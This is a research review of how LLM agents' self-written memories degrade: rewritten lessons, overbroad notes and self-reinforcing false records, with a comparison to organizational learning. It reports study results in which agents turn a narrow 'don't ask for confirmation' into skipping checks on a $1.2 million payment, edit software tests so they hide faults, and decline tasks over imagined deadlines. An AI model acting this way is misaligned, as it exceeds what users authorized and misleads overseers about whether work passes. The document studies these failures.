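Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested whether consolidation does damage even when the underlying experience is good. Their clearest test used 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. The puzzles were in the style of ARC-AGI, a benchmark in which the solver sees pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns one into the other. The researchers showed the model correct solutions to the same puzzles one at a time, and it updated its written lessons after each. After ten rounds, it could solve only about half of the puzzles with those lessons in its prompt.

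Summaries of this result disagree because the paper's abstract reports that the model failed on 54% of the puzzles, when 54% is the share it still solved. The introduction gives the failure rate as 46%, the results section reports that accuracy fell to 54%, and the graph shows accuracy of 52.6%, or 10 of 19 puzzles.

When the model wrote its lessons in one pass over all the solutions, it still solved all 19 puzzles. The researchers had picked puzzles that the model had already solved, and some of those successes may have been lucky. But that would have lowered the scores under both methods, so the difference between them suggests that the repeated updates caused the decline.

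A larger test used 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory at least once in ten attempts. The model's average success rate was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of consolidation, and 38.5% after ten. The drop after one round could be due to chance.

Zhang and colleagues also restricted how the model could update its lessons, to find out which part of the process caused the damage.

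| How the model updated its memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrote existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Added lessons with the old ones in view, but changed nothing | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted lessons, but rewrote nothing | 64.0% |
| Added lessons without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Kept the episodes and wrote no lessons | 76.6% |

Reading old lessons while writing new ones seems to do more damage than rewriting the old ones, although Zhang and colleagues call rewriting the most damaging single step. In their results, banning rewrites alone recovers about 7 percentage points, and hiding the old lessons as well recovers another 20. A model therefore seems to carry errors forward from its earlier conclusions even if it cannot change them. The remaining gap of about 7 points comes from turning episodes into lessons.

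Keeping episodes also helped on AlfWorld's household tasks, where GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 54% of the time without memory and 90% with a log of past episodes in its prompt. It succeeded 58% to 79% of the time with lessons that three published methods generated from the same experience without an answer key. The differences were smaller on AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks in simulated apps. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best there with one of the lesson-writing methods, at 74%, compared with at most 70% for any version of the logs. The logs were summaries of single episodes, so their advantage may come more from keeping episodes separate than from keeping every detail.

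A single bad lesson can cause some of the harm. In a simulated online shop, the agent's success rate rose when the researchers deleted one stored workflow that had led it to keep clicking through pages of results instead of buying the product.

Evidence that the strongest models suffer the same decline is weaker. Zhang and colleagues gave a coding agent full control over its own memory and tested it with four recent models. With GPT-5.5, accuracy was 78% without memory, peaked at 80% and ended at 68% after 400 steps. With Claude Sonnet 5, accuracy rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%. The scores appear to come from about 50 puzzles, so a ten-point fall may reflect only five puzzles. Each peak is also the highest of several noisy scores, so it is probably partly luck and a later fall is more likely.

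### Lessons applied outside their conditions

A lesson's conditions are easy to lose because the lesson works just as well without them on the task that produced it. On a large file, for example, "Never use the converter" works as well as the original lesson.

Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, therefore tested lessons on other tasks too. Their agent wrote a lesson after each episode, and they compared the agent's scores with and without that lesson in four groups of cases: cases close to the original episode, new cases of the kind the lesson was meant for, cases that looked similar but called for something different, and tasks the agent had already solved.

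Many lessons helped in the new cases they were meant for but did harm in cases that only looked similar. Broad lessons did more harm than specific ones, including on tasks the agent could already do. When the agent kept lessons because they improved results on the original episode, errors could build up as it added more lessons. Some harmful lessons contained a valid rule, and narrowing the conditions under which they applied kept much of the benefit while reducing the harm. Tang and colleagues propose testing each lesson on all these kinds of cases before storing it permanently.

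An agent can make a lesson too broad when writing it or when applying it. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these errors by scope. The scope of an experience is the set of situations in which the agent would be right to act on it, and the scope of a note is the set of situations its wording covers. If the note's scope includes any situation outside the experience's scope, the agent made the lesson too broad when writing it. If the agent acts on the note in a situation outside the note's scope, it made the lesson too broad when applying it.

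Suppose an agent should act without asking only in routine clean-ups, which make up 30% of its later tasks. If the agent follows its notes exactly, a note that limits acting without asking to routine clean-ups will lead it to the right choice every time. If the note leaves out that limit, the agent will wrongly act without asking in the other 70% of tasks.

In one experiment, a user told an agent to stop asking for confirmation during minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote in one note that the user "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". Across five models, a judge model rated 93% of 599 such notes as broader than the user's instruction.

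The agents then faced simulated high-stakes tasks in new sessions, including a payment run of $1.2 million to an unverified account. Without memory, Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check in less than 1% of episodes. With their own notes, Sonnet did so in 66% to 81% of episodes and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the kind of task. With transcripts of the original conversations instead, the rates for the two models ranged from 10% to 60%. Keeping the history reduced the harm in most comparisons but did not remove it, because the agents also inferred too broad a rule from the transcripts.

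Those notes recorded what a user wanted, whereas another experiment by Liang and colleagues is closer to learning from experience. Agents first worked on ten repairs in which the code was correct but a software test was outdated, so the right fix was to change the test. They were then given 50 cases in which the test was right and the code was broken. In 82% of episodes with its own notes, Claude Sonnet 5 changed the test so that it no longer revealed the fault, compared with 1% with transcripts and 3% with no memory.

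Nothing in the ten repairs was misleading. The agents often recorded that a test should be updated when it disagrees with the code, which is good advice only if the code is correct. But the transcripts did not protect every model. Sonnet 4.6 hid the fault in 45% of episodes when it had the transcripts, compared with 11% when it had no memory. Almost all the models were from one company, and the researchers designed the permission scenarios to reveal harm, so the figures do not measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

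### How much harm memory does on ordinary tasks

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, studied ordinary benchmark tasks, including household chores, science experiments and customer service. They collected 355 runs in which an agent with memory failed a task that it had solved in all three attempts without memory. A language model then compared each failed run with a successful one and classified the cause of the failure.

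| Cause of failure | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent followed a wrong lesson | 70 | 20% |
| It applied a valid lesson outside its conditions | 41 | 12% |
| It misused a valid lesson | 45 | 13% |
| It overlooked a better lesson | 28 | 8% |
| No link to memory | 171 | 48% |

Some of the wrong lessons were probably misdiagnoses when first written, so later rewriting can't explain them. In one case, the agent had stored a rule that a household task involving a lamp ends once the object is next to the lit lamp. The episode behind the rule contradicted it, but the agent had only the rule and failed a task it could otherwise do.

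The count needs a baseline because agents do not behave the same way every time. When Lee and colleagues reran the agent without memory, it failed 9.7% of the tasks that it had solved in most earlier attempts. With existing memory systems, it failed such tasks at similar or higher rates. Memory also helped the agent solve tasks that it usually failed, so every system in the comparison raised the average score.

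Their own system links each lesson to the episode behind it and instructs the agent to check the episode when the lesson is unclear, conflicts with another or came from a failure. The agent averaged 90.2% with the links and 87.0% with the same lessons but no links. It did better with the links on all eight sets of tasks, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. This is fairly direct evidence that losing the history hurts performance, although the instruction to check may also have helped.

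Even the lessons without links raised the average score in this experiment from 79.5% to 87.0%. With them, the agent failed 6.5% of the tasks it usually solved, a smaller share than in the reruns without memory. They did less harm than the lessons in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because each one included the conditions in which it applied and nobody rewrote it afterwards.

### When an agent's own notes become evidence

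An agent that reads its earlier conclusions may also count them as new observations, much as Asadolahi and colleagues' agent relied on its own inflated grades. Suppose an agent reads that the converter fails on large files, uses the other tool, and then notes that it avoided the converter because it fails on large files. After seven such runs, the memory contains eight notes against the converter, all based on a single failure.

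Starting from even odds, if eight independent reports, each with a 70% chance of being right, all agreed, the claim would be 99.9% likely to be true. But seven of these eight reports are copies, so the claim is still only 70% likely.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, measured how this loop develops. They gave a model a memory of ten records about an invented company, nine of which had one digit wrong in a financial figure. At each of 150 steps, the model read eight randomly chosen records, answered a question about the figure and added its answer to the memory, from which nothing was removed.

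The model had no other source, so it was reasonable at first to believe nine records out of ten. But the 150 answers it added contained no new information. In 220 runs with five small models, the false figure ended up in more than half of the records 173 times and in less than a third 39 times. Only eight runs ended in between. If all 150 added answers are false, a memory that starts with 9 false records out of 10 ends with 159 out of 160, or 99.4%.

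The runs split this way because the models became more likely to repeat the false figure as more of the records they read contained it. In a simulation, a reader that gave the false answer 30% of the time regardless of the records ended up in the middle range in 113 of 300 runs. The false figure took over even more often when half of the original records were wrong, so nearly all the records in memory could come to agree even though the original evidence favoured neither answer.

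Some obvious safeguards failed. A rule that accepted only answers that agreed with the majority made things worse, because it rejected corrections once most of the records were false. Labelling the records the model had written itself did not help, because the label did not show whether a record was true.

Adding verified records helped, especially early on. The false figure took over in 47% of runs without verified records, 40% when they came at the end, 33% when they were spread out and 20% when they came at the start. One true record makes up a much larger share of a memory with 11 records than of one with 160. Each percentage comes from only 15 runs, but the order was the same in a larger sample.

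The false figure also took over in all 20 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model. Prior knowledge offered some protection. When the questions were about real capital cities and every record was false, the models repeated the false answer 71% of the time for the facts on which their prior knowledge was weakest and 41% for those on which it was strongest.

Chen and colleagues studied facts rather than lessons about what to do, and their results depend on how the memory works. When the system chose records by similarity to the question, as many agents do, the rate at which the false figure took over changed by as much as 50 percentage points. Other systems also replace old records, which the system they tested could not do.

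### Whether lessons govern what agents do

All of this matters only if agents act on their lessons. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) give reasons to doubt that they do. They tested four memory systems, including ExpeL and ReasoningBank, with 13 models. In some runs they garbled the lessons or replaced them with symbols or irrelevant statements such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion". In others they altered the stored episodes in similar ways.

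Agents often did much worse when their episodes were changed, but changing their lessons usually made little difference. In one system, success on household tasks fell from 78.4% to 47.8% when the agent received irrelevant episodes, but only to 77.6% when symbols replaced its lessons. ReasoningBank gives the agent no episodes that could overshadow the lessons. Removing its lessons lowered success, but replacing them with irrelevant text or symbols hardly did, which suggests that the agents were not benefiting from what the lessons meant.

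The garbling was mild. In the example given, a few words are missing but most of the advice is still readable, so an agent could have followed it. This objection does not apply to the symbols or the irrelevant statements, which contained no useful advice.

A more serious problem is that the researchers measured average success. If a lesson makes five tasks in a hundred succeed and five others fail, the average stays the same although the lesson changed ten results. Zhao and colleagues themselves describe failures caused by lessons. In one, a customer asked how much refund to expect for a cancelled order. The agent cited a stored lesson against opening an order's details when the total is visible, and gave the wrong amount. Without lessons, it opened the order and gave the right amount.

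Other experiments show more directly that a lesson's content can change what an agent does. After a chance failure, Nakayashiki's models named the worse tool far more often when the prompt included a lesson than when it included an irrelevant fact instead. Liang and colleagues' notes about confirmation had a much larger effect.

These results are compatible if a lesson matters mainly when it gives a clear instruction about a choice that nothing else in the prompt settles. Nakayashiki and Liang and colleagues measured exactly the choice that their lessons concerned. A general tip about refining a search query affects perhaps one step in a long task and may duplicate the model's prior knowledge. Zhao and colleagues likewise blame vague lessons, tasks that models can do from prior knowledge, and agents' tendency to attend mostly to the current run. Agents may also follow stored episodes when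 they have them, but this is not always safer, because they repeat outdated calls from episodes too.

A better test would reverse the lesson instead of garbling it. Some agents would read that the converter fails on large files, others would read that it works best on large files, and the researchers would count how often each group used the converter.

If agents mostly follow clear instructions, rewriting a lesson could make it more influential as it becomes less accurate. An agent that reads "file size may be the cause" still has to decide whether to use the converter, but one that reads "never use the converter" would just avoid it. Nobody has tested this directly, but Liang and colleagues found that notes the judge rated as broader did not consistently lead to more unsafe actions, which counts against a simple version of the idea.

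## How far the comparison with organizations holds

The case for expecting agents to make the same errors as organizations is an argument from precedent. It has three premises:

1. Agents learn through the same steps as organizations.
2. The errors come from those steps and from scarce, noisy experience, not from human psychology or office politics.
3. Agents meet such experience when people use them for real work.

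If all three were true, agents should make the same errors. Each is only partly true, so the argument is a good reason to look for these errors but not to assume they occur.

### Many agents never write a lesson

*Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which compares the source code of coding agents, lists five that keep nothing from one task to the next, including SWE-agent and OpenHands. Five others, which developers run from the command line, have some lasting memory. In two of those, Cline and Gemini CLI, the model writes its own standing instructions.

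An agent with a memory may not use it. In *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), coding agents had working tools for saving notes, and their instruction files mentioned memory 32 times, yet they wrote at most one note. Another agent never consulted the four relevant notes available to it in 114 turns. The research agents described earlier write lessons reliably because the program around the model makes them do so after every run.

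Some memory systems store facts instead of conclusions about what works. *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026) describes one. In its example, the coding assistant Copilot notes that three files must contain the same version number and cites the lines where the number appears. An agent is supposed to read those lines before relying on the note. Copilot can write such a note without having succeeded or failed at anything, so this is not trial-and-error learning. The check also works only because the answer is in the code, whereas reading code cannot settle whether a backup tool failed by chance.

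The comparison with organizations fits agents that must turn outcomes into lessons, such as Reflexion and ReasoningBank, much better than it fits language agents in general.

### Where the errors come from

Levitt and March trace the errors to human judgement, to features of organizations, and to the structure of experience. Only the last can be assumed to apply to AI agents without further evidence.

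Levitt and March list habits of human judgement, such as overestimating the probability of events that happened, looking for causes close to their effects, and assuming that big effects have big causes. Language models may share these habits, but each one needs its own test. Horowitz and Plonsky's models followed the latest result even more than people did. Nakayashiki cites an experiment on legal responsibility in which hindsight affected models' judgements much more than people's. Neither result is evidence about the other habits on the list.

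People in organizations can also misjudge results to protect their careers, a motive that a single agent lacks. Leaders tend to credit successes to their own actions and blame failures on other people or on circumstances, and supporters of a failing policy may claim that nobody pursued it vigorously enough. But office politics also restrains false confidence, because people who opposed a decision have little reason to call it a success, and new leaders tend to judge their predecessors' results harshly. An agent that grades its own work has no such opponents unless a designer adds them.

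Experience that is scarce, repetitive and hard to disentangle limits what any learner can know, but it does not force anyone to draw a confident false conclusion. It also cannot explain why Nakayashiki's models, which all had equivalent evidence, reacted so differently to a chance failure. Errors that require a false belief therefore also depend on the models' own judgement.

Other errors can occur without bad judgement. The careful purchasing manager often lost a better supplier because she stopped collecting evidence about it, and an agent that chose the same way would have the same problem.

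### What agents meet in real use

In most of the experiments on agents, researchers created the conditions they studied. Nakayashiki, for instance, assigned each tool's success or failure and did not estimate how often working agents face such choices. There is less evidence from agents in daily use, and most of it comes from people reporting on their own systems.

In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) describes six weeks with coding agents that maintained his personal records. His policy was to turn any mistake that could plausibly recur into a written rule or an automatic check. Of 118 recorded failures, 23 led to a written rule, 38 to code, and 57 only to a correction. So rules based on a single failure do arise in practice, at least under a policy that requires them.

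He then restored saved copies of the repository and replayed five of the failures on Claude Sonnet 5.5, with and without their fixes. The agent finished four of the tasks, and in three of those the failure never occurred, even without the fix. He suggests that newer models may no longer make some of the mistakes. But the original failures may instead have been rare. If a mistake happens in 10% of attempts, there is a 73% chance that it won't occur in three replays. Only one of the three replays tested whether a written rule was still needed.

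Chance failures may be less common in real systems than in the experiments. *Memory as Infrastructure* (Helwig, 2026) reports on one coding agent over eight months. In the last two months, the small programs that ran its memory failed 85 times in 78,933 runs. Almost all of these failures had identifiable, fixable causes, and 84 came in the first three weeks of that period. In such a system, it makes sense to change something after one failure. But these were local programs, and outside services are probably less predictable. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi attributes 14 of his 118 failures to the agent software or its providers.

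There is better evidence that working agents follow rules with no record of why they were written. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked 247,694 instructions in files that coding agents read before they start work, across 1,867 software repositories. The average file more than tripled in length over its lifetime. Only 0.9% of the instructions included a reason, and the older an instruction was, the less likely anyone was to delete it. Chakrabarti attributes this to maintainers forgetting why an instruction is there and being afraid to remove it. Because both people and agents write these files, the data show how rules persist but don't measure how often agents draw them from bad evidence.

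### Advantages that organizations lack

An agent can keep a complete log with little effort. *PROJECTMEM* (2026) describes a system that records every problem, attempted fix and decision in a log that nobody rewrites. A program then compiles the agent's summary from that log. In *Recursive Organization Improvement*, Wang (2026) simulated teams choosing between ways of working. Keeping all past evidence raised the net value per task from 0.452 to 0.480 while conditions were stable, but it slowed the teams' response when the best way of working changed.

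An agent can also fail to use a record it has. Early in Helwig's project, the agent proposed building something that already existed in three consecutive sessions, although the design documents were in the prompt each time.

Resets are a bigger advantage. No company can return to last March and launch its product at a different price, but Hassanzadeh Aliabadi ran 30 replays in ten minutes for about $3.55. The resets were imperfect because the agents could still read the real date from the computer. In 7 of the 30 replays, they concluded that old deadlines were imminent and declined the task. Some actions, such as sending an email to a customer, can't be reset at all. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) call the ability to undo past changes the rarest capability.

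When resets work, an agent can run the same task many times. Suppose one tool works 84% of the time and another 60%, and the agent has no log of past runs. It tries each tool equally often, picks the one with more successes, and chooses at random if they tie.

| Runs of each tool | Worse tool ahead | Level | Agent picks the worse tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6% | 56.8% | 38% |
| 5 | 10.4% | 19.5% | 20% |
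| 10 | 6.7% | 9.5% | 11% |
| 20 | 2.7% | 3.2% | 4% |

After running each tool once, the agent chooses the wrong one almost two times in five, mostly because the tools often tie. The error rate falls to about one in 23 if it runs each tool twenty times.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If there is a 10% chance that the better tool is down for the whole test, the agent will pick the worse tool about 14% of the time after twenty runs. Extra runs in the same hour cannot bring this below 10%. Spreading the runs over several days would help.

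An operator who runs many copies of an agent in parallel can also test a new lesson by giving it to a random half of the sessions. The company with 100 sales offices could learn whether its second sign-off helped because half of the offices happened not to use it.

### When every copy learns the same thing

Organizations spread routines slowly and unevenly, so some people keep working the old way for a while, and their results can be compared with those of people who have switched. An operator can give a lesson to every agent session at once, which leaves no sessions without the lesson for comparison.

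Fast copying is useful when the lesson is right. In *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026), a team had approved one of two login modules, and nothing in the code indicated which. New sessions without memory chose the wrong module every time, but none did so after one session recorded the decision. GitHub likewise lets Copilot features use facts that another feature has stored.

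A wrong lesson would spread as fast as a correct one. If 500 sessions followed it and used the tool with a 60% success rate instead of the one with 84%, the next round of runs would have about 120 extra failures. Trying the lesson in ten sessions first would add two or three.

An expiry date limits how long such a lesson lasts. GitHub (2026) deletes Copilot's memories after 28 days. But agents can renew a memory they have checked and found useful, so a popular but mistaken one could persist if the check doesn't expose the mistake.

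Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks. If the errors of *n* copies have a pairwise correlation of *r*, averaging their judgements reduces noise only as much as averaging *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judgements. With a correlation of 0.2, averaging twenty copies reduces noise about as much as averaging four independent judges, and even a thousand copies are equivalent to fewer than five.

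Agreement can also come from copying, as when organizations hear their own views repeated back to them. Wang describes two reviewers whose public record is the same whether they share an error or one has copied the other. Hiding the first reviewer's verdict from the second would prevent copying but not remove a shared error, so a designer needs to know which one caused the agreement.

### Which organizational remedies have been tried on agents

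Waiting for more evidence before changing a routine has also been tested in AI agents. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, revisions chosen after 100 runs did better on new tasks than revisions chosen after five. This fits the case for slow learning where breakdowns are rare. But each series had 30 rounds, so the slower method used 3,000 test runs and the faster one 150. Levitt and March point out that studying one situation for longer leaves less time to learn about others. The experiment did not compare equal numbers of runs, so when the number is fixed, testing fewer changes more thoroughly might not be better.

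Levitt and March also recommend large changes, one at a time. This is hard to reconcile with their advice on patience, which includes making changes smaller. But the effects of large changes are easier to see. At the usual 5% significance level, an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in success rate from 60% to 84% requires about 50 runs of each version, while detecting one from 60% to 66% requires about 1,000.

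Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's replays follow half of this advice, since the two versions of the repository differed by a single fix, a check for outdated counts in the documentation. Without the check, the agent left errors in all three runs. With it, the agent left none in two runs and declined the task in the third. The comparison is clear, but it rests on only six runs.

Testing one change at a time can mislead when rules overlap. If two instructions prevent the same mistake, removing either one alone does no harm, so both look unnecessary until somebody deletes them together. The median file in Chakrabarti's data has 39 instructions, and testing every combination would take about 550 billion versions. Maintainers more often delete most of a file at once, which reveals little about any single rule. After these deletions, the files grew back faster than before.

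Because accidents are rare, organizations supplement them as evidence with hypothetical histories, which are accounts of events that could have happened. Levitt and March warn that such accounts add their own errors. An agent can often run the alternative instead of imagining it. The replays above did this for single fixes, and Naagarajan and Streif's replays did it for failed customer-service runs. A replay still depends on how well somebody has reconstructed the original situation, as the problem with the dates shows.

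The results on varied experience are harder to interpret, and none described so far isolates the benefit that Zollo found in banks with more varied acquisitions. Zhu and colleagues' system, which mixes different models, did better than the systems it was compared with but also differed from them in other ways. Ye and colleagues varied only the order of an agent's tasks, not the kinds of task.

Codifying experience seemed to protect the banks Zollo studied, and agents that write lessons do this automatically. For these agents, what they write matters more than whether they write. Changing the writing instructions reduced the harm from chance failures in Nakayashiki's experiment, but the benefits of the failure signals that Dixit and colleagues extracted were less certain.

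Chakrabarti tested whether recording the reasons for a rule helps. A model had to work out the hidden requirements of writing tasks from its failures, revising a set of instructions over 51 rounds. The final set was 1.4% larger than the reference set when the model could attach a comment to each instruction explaining why it was there, and 211% larger when it could not. Both sets met only 44% of the requirements, so the comments kept the instructions short without making them work better. In a 15-round version of the test, comments copied from unrelated tasks produced sets at least as short as real comments did, so a short set is poor evidence that the model understood the reasons for its instructions.

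Organizations also codify rules as controls that staff cannot ignore, such as a payment system that requires two signatures. The equivalent for an AI agent is an automatic check. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's check on outdated counts blocked the faulty version, and its message identified what to correct. By contrast, a written rule about estimating how long tasks take made no difference to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which overestimated in two of three runs with the rule and two of three without it. Checks can also block harmless edits, as one of his did when the text merely quoted a forbidden command.

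### Learning compared with its alternatives

Levitt and March add that learning should be compared with serious alternatives, not with perfection. One alternative for an agent is to have no memory. GitHub compared agents with and without memory in randomized tests with its customers. Developers accepted 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memory and 83% when it did not. Positive feedback on its code reviews rose from 75% to 77% with memory. GitHub was testing its own product, and a change that a developer accepts may still contain mistakes, but the results are evidence from ordinary work that memory can be worth having. The memories held facts that an agent can check, so the results do not show whether lessons about causes are equally useful. Ye and colleagues' agents sometimes did worse with such lessons than agents without memory.

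Rules written by people are another imperfect alternative. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites an experiment in which randomly selected rules helped coding agents about as much as rules people chose carefully.

Sometimes the alternative is simple arithmetic, as with Nakayashiki's logs, where an agent could pick the tool with the higher success rate. The standard is lower without a log. An agent that has tried each tool only once will still pick the better one 62% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.
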